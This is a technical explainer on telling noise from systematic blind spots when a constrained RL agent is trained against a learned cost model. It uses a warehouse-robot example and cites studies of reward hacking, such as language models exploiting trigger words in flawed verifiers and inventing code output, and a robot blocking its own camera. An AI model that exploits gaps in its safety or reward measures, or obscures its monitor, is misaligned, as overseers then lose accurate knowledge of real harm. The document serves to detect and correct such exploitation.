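# Diagnosing whether a constrained agent is exploiting noise or blind spots in its cost model

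## Learned cost models and two kinds of error an agent can profit from

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and rewarding it for the results. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which measures how unsafe each action was. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost below a limit. Sometimes a programmer can write the cost as a formula. Where safety is a matter of judgement, as with a reckless overtaking manoeuvre or a harmful answer from a chatbot, developers collect examples, ask people to label them safe or unsafe, and train another program, called a cost model, to score new cases. Like every learned model, it makes mistakes, and an agent that trains against it can end up in dangerous states that the model scores as safe.

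This can happen in two ways. Any set of estimates contains some scattered error, so an agent that picks the options with the lowest estimated cost will tend to pick ones whose cost the model happened to underestimate. Alternatively, the model may be wrong about a whole kind of situation, and the agent may have found that situation and stayed in it. Both at first produce a low predicted cost and a string of near misses, but they need different fixes.

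### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step t the agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and a cost c(sₜ, aₜ). A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the problem in its standard form:

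maximize J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over possible episodes, γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit. Because d bounds an average, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still have bad episodes, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states. One near miss therefore does not prove that the cost model has failed.

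Many algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that converts cost into lost reward and that Kushwaha and colleagues describe as a price. The agent maximizes r − λc. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier by the rule λ ← λ + α(J_C − d), where α is a small step size, and keeps it from falling below zero. λ rises when the cost J_C exceeds the limit d, which penalizes unsafe actions more heavily, and falls when the cost is below the limit.

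A hypothetical warehouse robot carries crates from the shelves to a packing station. It earns one point per crate and incurs a cost of one for every second it spends too close to a person. Its operators allow an average of two such seconds per hour. (The numbers are invented and undiscounted.) With the multiplier at 0.5, each second too close to a person offsets half the reward for a delivery.

### Where the predicted cost comes from

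The distance at which the robot is too close to a person depends on its speed, its load, and perhaps whether the person has noticed it. So the operators train a cost classifier, a cost model that outputs a probability of violation. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes one way to do this. An evaluator watches segments of recorded runs and labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Every state in the segment gets the same label. A neural network then learns to output the probability that a state and action are safe by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network puts less probability on the assigned label. The cost is 1 if the probability of "safe" is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A standard constrained RL algorithm trains the agent on those costs, the new policy produces new runs, and the evaluator labels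 some of them.

Language models can be trained in much the same way. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the cost model scores whole responses, and training estimates the constraint from a moving average of those scores. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that this cost model learns both from labels of which of two responses is less safe and from labels of whether each one is unsafe. Comparisons alone would only rank the responses, so the safe/unsafe labels are needed to set the zero point that a limit requires.

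In both designs the multiplier responds to predicted cost. True cost is what a simulator, an audit or the person whose judgement counts would report, and it affects training only through the labels. The gap is true cost minus predicted cost on the states the agent reaches. When the limit binds, training holds the robot's predicted cost near two seconds per hour. If an audit of the video then finds five seconds per hour, the gap is three seconds per hour.

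An error that is harmless in a reward model can matter in a cost model, because a cost model has to get the level right as well as the order. If a reward model overrates every option by the same amount, the best option stays the best. If a cost model underrates every option by the same amount, the order is also unchanged, but the agent can exceed the limit without the model showing it. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a small error near the threshold can push the multiplier in the wrong direction. The paper is discussing the cost critic, a separate learned estimate of the total cost still to come, but the output of a labelled cost model goes into the same comparison with d.

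Cost models can also err towards caution. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes one that penalized harmless responses because they contained words such as "dangerous" or "lock picking". In Chirra and colleagues' method, safe states that often share a segment with an unsafe one can be wrongly classified as unsafe, and the paper proves that, with enough feedback, its idealized classifier makes only this kind of error. Such errors reduce reward because the agent learns to avoid safe states it could have used. However, the proof assumes that the feedback covers every state, and nothing guarantees that the classifier errs towards caution in states the feedback misses. Chirra and colleagues warn that the model is prone to error in states absent from its training data and that the policy keeps reaching such states as it learns, so their method sends novel runs to the evaluator.

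### What "noise" means in a fixed network

A trained network such as the robot's classifier returns the same number every time it is shown the same scene, so averaging repeated readings doesn't reduce its error as it would a noisy thermometer's. Its errors are noise only in the sense that training on a different sample of clips, or from a different random seed, would have put them elsewhere.

Some definitions of random and systematic error do not fit learned cost models. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies errors in verifiers, the programs that check a language model's answers during training. It defines an error as random if, given whether the answer is right, the error does not depend on the question or the answer, and as systematic if it does. Random error is usually modeled by flipping the verdict with a fixed probability. By this definition, every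 error of a trained cost model is systematic, because the network's output depends only on its input.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". They built a grader whose errors were fixed but had no pattern. It rewarded a wrong answer whenever a hash, a scrambling function that always gives the same output for the same input, landed in a set 35% of its range. After training, this grader rewarded 83–85% of the models' wrong answers on the training questions. On new questions it rewarded only 35–36%, the rate expected by chance, because the models had memorized the rewarded errors one by one.

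Errors in a cost model differ in whether they would survive retraining on fresh data or labels, and in whether the agent can steer towards them. The agent can steer towards an error if some feature it can observe or bring about marks the error out, so that finding one instance by luck leads it to the next. Noise is error that would come out differently after retraining and follows no pattern the agent can steer towards. A blind spot is a region the agent can reach in which the cost model systematically scores unsafe states as safe.

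In the warehouse, noise comes from borderline clips. One reviewer marks a pass as too close and another accepts a similar one, so the classifier's scores end up slightly too low for one stretch of floor and slightly too high for the next. For a blind spot, suppose that nearly all the labelled clips show people standing or walking. A worker who crouches at a bottom shelf has a low outline, which the classifier scores like a stack of crates. Retraining on more clips of the same sort would not correct that error, and the robot can trigger it at will by taking the aisles where the stock sits low.

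Yue and Vance also tested a patterned error. One of their judges, a language model, rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model it trained then refused 98% of such capitals on new questions. When they set only the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand, in a training set of 750 questions, refusals moved from 5% to 90%. The judge erred towards caution, and the setting is far from robotics, but the result is good evidence that a learner turns a patterned error into a general rule.

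A warehouse robot that works the same floor every day can also learn patternless errors one at a time, as the language model did with the hash grader, because it meets nearly the same states repeatedly, much as the model met its training questions. A network's errors are also never completely patternless, since it tends to give similar inputs similar scores. Noise and blind spots are the ends of a range, and a small pocket of low scores may fall between them.

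### When the two questions come apart

Outside the range of its training data, a cost model can make errors that would disappear on retraining but that an agent can still easily steer towards. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that image, language and medical models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, can match each other on held-out data but diverge sharply elsewhere. They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the data are misleading and every retrained model would have the same defect.

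Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the effect in reward models, which score how much people would like a piece of text. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models of the same kind with different random seeds. Accuracy on held-out data varied by about a percentage point or less across these models, yet optimizing against one of them exploited errors specific to that model. When one model was used to pick the best of several candidate texts, models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen texts markedly lower, and training a language model against one reward model made the disagreement worse.

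Suppose the warehouse opens a mezzanine from which nobody has labelled a clip. Extrapolating from other areas, one classifier might score it as safe and its replica might score it as unsafe, and the operators installed one of the two by chance. But the robot can drive up a ramp to the mezzanine. If the installed classifier scores the whole area as safe, it has a blind spot there, even though retraining might remove it.

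The opposite combination is an error that persists but that the agent cannot steer towards. Perhaps reviewers regularly misjudge the distance of visitors in pale coats, and the robot has no control over when those visitors arrive. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that systematic errors that are tied to particular inputs and that the trained model cannot trigger slowly erode accuracy or stay bounded. Such an error would add to the robot's gap from the first day, and the robot would gain little from it through further optimization.

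### How a blind spot turns into behaviour

Targeted exploitation occurs when an agent's behaviour concentrates in a blind spot of its cost model because the low predicted cost there increases its net reward. Suppose a route through the low-shelf aisles gains the robot 0.4 deliveries per hour but brings it too close to crouching workers for three seconds. At a multiplier of 0.5, those seconds should incur a penalty of 1.5 points, giving the route a net loss of 1.1. But the classifier counts zero seconds, so the route gains 0.4 and training makes it more frequent.

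An agent may also never exploit a blind spot in its cost model. Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in an otherwise correct checker of arithmetic answers, so that it accepted any response containing a certain word. (A checker that accepts a wrong answer corresponds to a cost model that scores an unsafe state as safe.) Gupta and Joshi report that the model's true accuracy reached 85.6% with clean training, but only 64.3% when the trigger word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "python", the model began writing code and inventing the code's output. Gupta and Joshi add that the model never exploited a flaw that fired only half the time. The damage depended on how much better than average a response with the trigger scored, multiplied by how often the model already produced the trigger before training. Similarly, a robot that never happens to enter the low-shelf aisles can't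 learn that its cost model assigns them a low cost.

In the same experiments, moderate random flips mostly delayed learning. Systematic rejections of correct answers had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid whatever triggered them. These were toy tasks with deliberately added errors, and they concerned reward, but a similar asymmetry should hold for cost models. An agent should learn to avoid behaviour whose cost is overestimated and drift towards behaviour whose cost is underestimated.

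An agent can exploit errors in its cost model without knowing that the model is wrong or intending harm. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* argues more generally that an optimizer pursuing high values of a proxy, without aiming for errors, will seek out places where the proxy exceeds the thing it stands for, because high values are common there. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) likewise attributes the exploitation of gaps in rules to training that maximizes reward, with no instruction to exploit them. "Targeted" therefore describes where the behaviour is concentrated and why it benefits the agent, without implying that the agent planned it.

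### The two causes and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) split the law into four forms. They write G for the goal and M for the metric that stands in for it. For the robot, G is low true cost and M is low predicted cost.

In the regressional form, M equals G plus random noise. Selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and lucky noise, so the chosen item's G falls short of its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric. This is the noise explanation, and something similar occurs in constrained reinforcement learning. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the cost critics of two standard algorithms with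 the average cost over 1,000 actual episodes, and found that the critics consistently underestimated cost during training. They attribute this to the algorithm minimizing over noisy estimates. However, this evidence concerns critics, whose errors also feed back into their own training targets, and a cost model trained on labels lacks that loop.

Extremal Goodhart covers most blind spots. It occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. First, the metric may leave out a term that was negligible in the observed range. For example, a classifier trained on clips of slow robots can ignore speed with little loss of accuracy until the reward for deliveries produces fast robots. Second, the relation itself may change beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low at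 speeds above its design limit. The example of the crouching workers is closer to this second case.

The causal form arises when an action on the system breaks the link between metric and goal. For example, a robot that carries a tall crate in front of its own camera lowers its predicted cost without moving any farther from people. The cost model again gives safe scores to a reachable set of unsafe states, so this is a blind spot, though the agent's own action creates it.

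Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. In some of the cases that Manheim and Garrabrant list, an agent anticipates how the regulator will use the metric. In a milder case, the regulator adds the metric to the agent's objective, and the agent's own optimization then produces extremal effects or makes regressional ones worse. Subtracting λ times the predicted cost from a robot's reward is an example of this milder case. The adversarial label therefore identifies who applies the pressure, but not whether the underlying error is noise or a blind spot.

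### What the answer changes

If the gap comes from noise, the operators can allow for selection by setting the limit below the one they want. They could also follow Wu and colleagues, who replace the cost critic's estimate with the mean of several networks' estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation. More clips of the same kind would help too, because they reduce the scatter.

Those measures can fail or backfire against a blind spot. If the operators halve the robot's limit, the multiplier rises, every second that the classifier does register is penalized more heavily, and the low-shelf aisles, where it registers nothing, become more attractive. Averaging also has limits. When *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) replaced a single evaluator with a group, the reward curve became smoother, but after long training true accuracy on school mathematics still fell while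 the reward kept rising. Fixing a blind spot requires data from the situations the model misses, which for the robot means clips of crouching workers. The twelve verdicts of Yue and Vance suggest that a small amount of such data is sometimes enough.

The opposite mistake, taking noise for a blind spot, is less serious but still wastes work. Operators who make it will relabel the handful of states where the robot happened to come too close, retrain, and find a different handful the following week. Five checks help distinguish noise from a blind spot: tracking true cost alongside predicted cost during training, varying how hard the agent searches, testing the cost model on the agent's own proposals, rescoring the agent's choices with replicas, and comparing the violating states with the training data.

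## What selection does to noisy scores and to a blind spot

Each of these checks compares what the operators observe with what probability theory predicts for noise or for a blind spot. The simplest agent to analyse picks the action with the lowest predicted cost from n candidates, which is best-of-n selection with safety as the only aim. Most constrained agents instead seek high reward among the candidates whose predicted cost is low enough, and some of the results are different for them.

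### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the warehouse robot has three equally safe routes to choose from, and each route's score contains an independent error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The route with the lowest score is on average less safe than its score suggests, although none of the scores was biased. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper about decision-makers who pick the project with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed. When the option with the lowest predicted cost is picked instead, the disappointment is the amount by which the true cost exceeds the predicted cost.

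Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which carries over to costs. Let i be the candidate with the lowest predicted cost and j the candidate with the lowest true cost. The true cost of i is at least that of j, and the predicted cost of i is at most that of j. Therefore

true cost of i − predicted cost of i ≥ true cost of j − predicted cost of j

The true costs alone determine j, so the right-hand side averages zero if the scores are unbiased. The gap on the left then averages zero or more. For a fixed network, "unbiased" means that each state's score would average to its true cost over many retrainings.

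The proof does not require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution. Even a cost model with no bias anywhere should therefore show a gap on the states an agent selects, so a positive gap is not in itself evidence of a blind spot. The operators can learn more from the gap's size and from how it changes with more search.

In the simplest example in the 2006 paper, which Ben-Haim reproduces, all candidates have the same true value and the errors follow a normal distribution. The average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two candidates, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the candidates' true values differ, because the best one is then usually chosen for its true value. With three candidates whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54, and with three standard deviations between them it is 0.07.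 The 2006 paper gave these last two figures as 0.22 and zero because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

An error shared by all the candidates doesn't change their order, so it produces the same gap with or without selection. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good candidates whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen candidate is overrated 75% of the time. If the errors always agree, it is overrated 50% of the time and the average disappointment is zero. Operators can therefore measure a constant bias by auditing randomly picked candidates, and attribute only the gap beyond that bias to selection.

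### How far to believe a low score

The next step is to ask what true cost to expect behind a given score. Write T for a candidate's true cost, E for the error and P = T + E for the predicted cost. Suppose that T is normal with mean μ, that E is normal with mean zero, and that the two are independent. Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. Define

k = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

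The quantity T − kP has zero covariance with P, because Cov(T − kP, P) = Var(T) − k(Var(T) + Var(E)) = 0. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance implies independence. Learning P therefore leaves the expected value of T − kP where it was, at μ − kμ, and adding kP back gives

E[T | P = p] = μ + k(p − μ)

The expected true cost lies a fraction k of the way from the mean to the score, an effect known as regression to the mean. If the errors vary as much as the true costs do, k is one half. Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* applies the same model to trials of interventions. When quality and trial noise both have a standard deviation of 1, a measured performance of 4 implies an expected quality of 2, with the other 2 attributed to luck.

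The expected true cost exceeds the predicted cost by (1 − k)(μ − p), a gap that grows linearly as the predicted cost falls below the mean. But because k is positive, the expected true cost falls too. More noise lowers k, which slows this improvement but never reverses it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula for reward models and show that it also holds approximately when the error is small and bounded. They conclude that under this kind of noise alone, true reward must always rise with predicted reward, so something else must have contributed to the downturn in their own experiments.

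Operators who know μ and k can also use the formula to correct each score, replacing it with its expected true cost before comparing it with the limit. Smith and Winkler recommend the general form of this correction, which is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution, a statement of what values were plausible before the estimate, and choose by the result. They prove that the curse then vanishes. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions should come from, and for a cost model, an audit of true costs can supply them. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on selection among the arms of randomized experiments, adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. For a constrained agent, the relevant quantity is the true cost of the states it selects, and a correction that is right on average over all states can be badly wrong for those states.

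### A worked example with and without a blind spot

Suppose true cost and error both have mean 0 and variance 1, so that k is one half and predicted cost has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The units are abstract, with 0 as the average cost and negative costs safer than average. The lowest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.54 for n = 10, −2.51 for n = 100 and −3.24 for n = 1,000. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the average predicted cost of the candidate the agent takes, and halving that gives its average true cost.

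Now the cost model also has a blind spot. On average, one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous, with a true cost of +3, but the model scores it −8. An ordinary candidate almost never scores below −8, so the agent takes a blind-spot candidate whenever its search includes one. The probability that a search of n candidates includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.0% for 10 candidates, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. At 1,000 candidates, the expected true cost is 0.37 × (−2.29) + 0.63 × 3, or about +1.05.

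| Candidates searched | Predicted cost, noise only | True cost, noise only | Predicted cost, with blind spot | True cost, with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.18 | −1.09 | −2.23 | −1.05 |
| 100 | −3.55 | −1.77 | −3.97 | −1.32 |
| 1,000 | −4.58 | −2.29 | −6.74 | +1.05 |

With 10 candidates, the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. With a blind spot, the true cost reaches its lowest point, about −1.37, at around 60 candidates and then rises. From about 550 candidates on, the agent would do better to choose at random. The predicted cost keeps falling, and faster than it would under noise alone, so an operator who watched only the predicted cost would think the agent was doing better with the blind spot, even as the true cost rises.

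Searches through 1,000 candidates average +1.05 but rarely end near that value. Each ends either in the blind spot, at +3, or among ordinary candidates, at about −2.29. Noise of this kind produces a single cluster of outcomes that shifts gradually as the search grows, so operators who audit a few dozen separate searches can look for a second cluster without waiting for the average to change direction.

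A test on randomly chosen states would barely detect the difference. The average size of the error rises from 0.80 to 0.81, and the correlation between predicted and true cost falls from 0.71 to 0.68. More than a third of random test sets with 1,000 states would contain no blind-spot states. The shrinkage correction doesn't help either. It turns a score of −8 into an expected true cost of −4, which is still seven points too optimistic.

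### Rare large errors

The result that true cost keeps falling depends on large errors being very rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post that later became a research paper, observes that in a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the points at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. If the probability of exceeding a value were instead inversely proportional to its cube, about half of the points beyond four would also be beyond five. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

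The difference matters because it affects how a very low predicted cost is likely to arise. With normal quantities, the most likely cause is a fairly low true cost combined with a fairly large lucky error, because an extreme value of either one would be much rarer. With heavy-tailed errors, a single enormous error is more likely than that combination. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) gives the textbook name for this, the catastrophe principle. When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. If an error of −100 accounts for a score of −100, the score gives no information about the true cost, and the state is as safe as a typical one.

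Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into theorems about an agent that accepts only options scoring above some threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If error and true value are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the accepted options returns to the average over all options. If instead the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit. For costs, the first theorem means that very strong selection for low predicted cost can cancel all of the true improvement, so a flattening true-cost curve does not prove a blind spot.

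The path to that limit can be misleading, because true value can rise and then fall even without a blind spot. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several cases with independent errors. When both true value and error are normal, true value keeps improving as selection tightens. When true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, true value improves and then plateaus. When the error instead follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed form, true value improves at first and then drops sharply back to what it was without selection. Their rough rule for power-law errors implies that keeping fewer than the top-scoring 14% of candidates can be counterproductive, even if score and truth have a correlation of 0.99.

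A variation on the worked example shows how this differs from a blind spot. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 again receives an extra error of −11, as with the blind spot, but at random, regardless of its true cost. The expected true cost is about −1.08 for 10 candidates, −1.61 for 100 and −0.97 for 1,000. It eventually rises here too, but stays below zero, the average for unselected candidates. With the blind spot it reached +1.05, because the error always fell on a dangerous state.

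Errors that are independent of true cost cannot make selection worse than a random choice. Given the same error, a candidate with a lower true cost gets a lower score, so it is at least as likely to be selected as one with a higher true cost. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes this point in an author's reply to a reader who thought "catastrophic" too strong a word for an outcome no worse than the starting point. For an agent that selects only on predicted cost, the result gives operators a more useful test than the shape of the curve. They can compare the true cost of the selected candidates with that of candidates drawn at random from the same pool. If the selected ones are reliably worse, the errors depend in some way on true cost.

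Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random strings of text fragments and, for one of the models, 16,000 responses written by a chatbot. Most of the scores looked close to normal, and one set was ambiguous. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error, so they suspect that the reversals others have seen in reward models come from dependence between error and true value. A cost classifier's output lies between 0 and 1, which rules out unbounded errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score avoids their catastrophic result. But many systems use the classifier's raw score, before it is squeezed into that range, and the raw score can take extreme values. Even a bounded classifier can give an unsafe state the same near-zero score as the safest one.

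### When the error depends on the true cost

The assumption that the noise is independent is the hardest to defend. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the usual worry about proxies is extremal failure, which is very different from adding independent noise. The authors agree that the assumption is strong and say they wanted to isolate the effect of noise.

If the error is not independent of the true value, selecting for a high score can do worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, yet the expected true value falls without limit as selection for a high score gets stronger. This happens because the error has a heavier tail when the true value is worse, so the highest scores come from the worst options. A cost model could therefore pass a check for average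 bias among dangerous states and still assign extremely low costs to a few of them, which selection would then favor.

In their simulation of a recommender system, an algorithm adjusts what it shows a user according to the user's responses, and the measure of its quality underestimates how much past recommendations change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, measured and true quality had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest measured quality scored 61,099 but had a true quality of 986, while the best one available had a true quality of 56,539. The search had picked an algorithm for which the measure's one wrong assumption caused a very large error.

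Dependence does not always do such damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the shrinkage formula to normal errors that are correlated with the true value. If true cost has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, the fraction k becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This stays positive whenever the true cost varies more than the error. It turns negative only if each extra point of true cost lowers the error by more than one point on average. A cost model like that would rank states backwards everywhere, so even the simplest test would expose it. A blind spot causes trouble because it reverses the ranking only in a region too small for a random test to detect.

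Noise that is larger in some regions than in others falls between independent noise and a blind spot. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates a trader who must choose when to sell a stock, using a computer's forecasts of the profit at randomly chosen times. The forecasts are unbiased and their errors are normally distributed, but the errors grow with distance into the future. As the number of forecasts increases, the highest one comes more often from distant dates, where forecasts are noisy and actual profits are poor. The trader's average profit therefore falls, eventually below that of choosing a date at random. When the trader instead uses a statistical model that allows for the growing noise, more forecasts help again.

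For a cost model, the equivalent of the distant dates is a region with few labelled examples, such as the warehouse's new mezzanine. If scores there vary widely, a large enough search will find a very low one, even if retraining would put the low scores in different places. If the mezzanine is also more dangerous than the rest of the floor, the true cost rises above the random baseline. From that result, the operators could infer that the errors depend on where the robot is, but not whether a retrained model would repeat them.

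Even an error pattern that sounds harmless can stop the improvement. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for options more than one standard deviation from the average and has unbiased normal error for the rest. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from the middle band, because a large error there is more likely than an extreme true value. Normal errors still favour the better edge of the band, so the true gain approaches one standard deviation, although Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero. With either limit, further selection achieves nothing once the gain is close to it. A cost model that scores very safe and very dangerous states perfectly could therefore produce a flat curve just because its scores for other states are noisy.

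### An agent that only has to pass

The agent discussed so far minimizes predicted cost. A constrained agent usually only needs to keep predicted cost below a limit, and it chooses among the plans that meet this limit by reward. The resulting harm depends on how reward correlates with true cost among those plans.

In the worked example, about 24% of candidates pass if passing requires a predicted cost of −1 or lower. Those that pass have an average predicted cost of −1.83 and an average true cost of half that, −0.92.

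If reward has no correlation with true cost or with the error, choosing the candidate with the highest reward amounts to choosing at random among those that pass. Kwa and colleagues mention this kind of agent as one interpretation of their threshold model. The agent's expected true cost is −0.92 whether it searches through 100 candidates or a million, and the gap doesn't grow. The blind spot raises the expected true cost only to −0.90, at any search size, because its candidates all pass but make up only 0.4% of those that do.

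At the other extreme, reward rises with true cost, so the agent picks the most dangerous candidate that the filter lets through. With noise alone, the expected true cost is about +0.57 after a search through 100 candidates and +1.22 after 1,000, although every chosen candidate has a predicted cost of −1 or lower. Adding the blind spot raises these figures to about +0.80 and +2.34. Comparing the agent's choices with random candidates can separate noise from a blind spot when the agent minimizes predicted cost, but not here, because true cost rises with search and exceeds the random baseline with or without the blind spot.

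Most real tasks fall between these extremes. If true cost changes linearly with reward among the candidates that pass, a reward z standard deviations above their average shifts the expected true cost by r × s × z, where r is the correlation between reward and true cost and s is the standard deviation of true cost, both measured among those candidates. In the example, s is about 0.79. About 240 candidates pass in a search of 1,000, and the highest reward among them is about 2.8 standard deviations above their average. A correlation of 0.4 is enough to bring the expected true cost back to about zero, which cancels the reduction from filtering. Such a correlation is plausible for the warehouse robot, since short routes and high speeds earn more deliveries and also bring it closer to people. Where the safer option also earns more, the correlation is negative and searching more candidates makes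 the agent safer.

The same thing happens with a cost classifier that only sorts states into safe and unsafe. Suppose that 10% of candidate states are unsafe and that the classifier randomly misjudges 5% of the safe states and 5% of the unsafe ones. Only 0.6% of the states it passes are unsafe, and an agent that chooses among them without favoring either kind will end up in an unsafe state at that rate. But if unsafe states always earn more, the agent takes one whenever its search includes one that the classifier missed. The probability is about 5% with 10 candidates, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. The classifier has no blind spot in this example, and its error rate is 5% regardless of the number of candidates.

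The margin by which dangerous states pass gives operators a better clue. Under normally distributed noise, a dangerous state needs a large favorable error to pass, and even larger errors are much rarer, so such states tend to pass narrowly. In the example where reward follows true cost, the candidate chosen from 1,000 has an average predicted cost of about −1.35, close to the threshold of −1. The blind-spot candidate passes with a predicted cost of −8. Dangerous states that pass by a wide margin are therefore hard to explain by light-tailed noise, though heavy-tailed noise could produce a few. A narrow pass doesn't rule out a blind spot, because the predicted cost in a blind spot may also be just below the threshold.

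Training with a Lagrange multiplier moves between the two kinds of selection. It favours low predicted cost while the agent is over the limit and gives reward more weight once the agent is within it. A rise in true cost while the agent is over the limit is stronger evidence against simple noise than the same rise within the limit, when the agent may just be taking risks that raise reward and pass the filter. Operators can tell the two phases apart by recording the multiplier along with the costs.

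### Predictions under each cause

In the table, both kinds of noise are independent of true cost and have the same scale in every state. The blind-spot column applies when the agent's search can reach the blind spot and errors elsewhere are light-tailed.

| Observation | Light-tailed noise | Heavy-tailed noise | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost as an agent that minimizes predicted cost searches harder | Keeps falling, more slowly than predicted cost | May fall, flatten and return towards the random baseline | Falls at first, then rises once the search reaches the region |
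| True cost of selected candidates compared with random ones | Lower | Lower or equal | Can be higher |
| Gap as predicted cost falls | Grows in proportion | Comes to account for nearly all of the further fall | Jumps when the agent enters the region |
| True cost when the agent seeks reward below a threshold | Steady if reward and true cost are uncorrelated, rising with search if risk pays | Same as for light-tailed noise | Nearly steady if uncorrelated and the region is small, rising towards the region's true cost if risk pays |
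| Margin by which dangerous states pass the threshold | Usually narrow | Occasionally wide | Can be wide every time |

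## Tracking predicted cost against true cost during training

The most direct way to see how the gap between predicted and true cost develops is to measure true cost at intervals while the agent trains. Predicted cost alone reveals little because, once the limit binds, training holds it near the limit regardless of what the cost model misses. The evidence from these measurements is observational, though. The policy, the multiplier and often the cost model all change between measurements, and some of those changes look like exploitation.

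### Running the audit

At regular intervals during training, operators save a checkpoint, which is a frozen copy of the policy, along with the current cost model and multiplier. They then run each frozen policy for a set number of new episodes and measure each episode's true cost. A simulator can give the exact value, but in the warehouse people have to review video. Operators also use the saved cost model to score the states recorded in those episodes. They then plot predicted cost, true cost, the gap between the two, and the multiplier against training time.

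If every second is simply safe or unsafe, the gap has two parts:

gap = missed violations − false alarms

Three missed seconds and three false alarms cancel out, so the two parts need curves of their own.

Reviewers should not see the model's scores, and they need a camera the robot cannot block. They also have to watch clips the model scored as safe, because those clips contain every violation it missed. If there is too much footage, they can watch all the flagged clips and a random 5% of the rest, and count each violation in that 5% twenty times.

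Some algorithms learn one policy while a second, more exploratory policy collects the data. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, point out that keeping the learned policy within the cost limit does not keep data collection within it. An audit of the collecting policy can therefore show violations that would not occur under the learned policy, so each policy needs its own curve.

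The order in which episodes finish can also bias an audit. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of agents with four processes collecting episodes in parallel. They note that a team that loses all its units may end its episode early, so high-cost episodes can finish first. An audit that stops at the first 300 finished episodes would overcount them. The operators should choose the 300 episodes before starting them and wait for all of them to finish.

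### Keeping the audit separate

Training the cost model on audit labels gets more use out of labels that are hard to collect, but it makes them less useful for auditing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a similar method. It first trains a cost model on stored comparisons, then labels a small number of the agent's own episodes during policy training and fine-tunes the cost model on them. This keeps the model up to date, but its agreement with labels it has already fitted is weak evidence about its errors elsewhere.

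Operators can use the same label to track the cost model's error and to train the model only if they record the frozen model's score before releasing the label for training. Even then, each release changes the curve they are tracking, because it may remove a blind spot that the agent had just begun to exploit. A separate stream of audit episodes avoids this.

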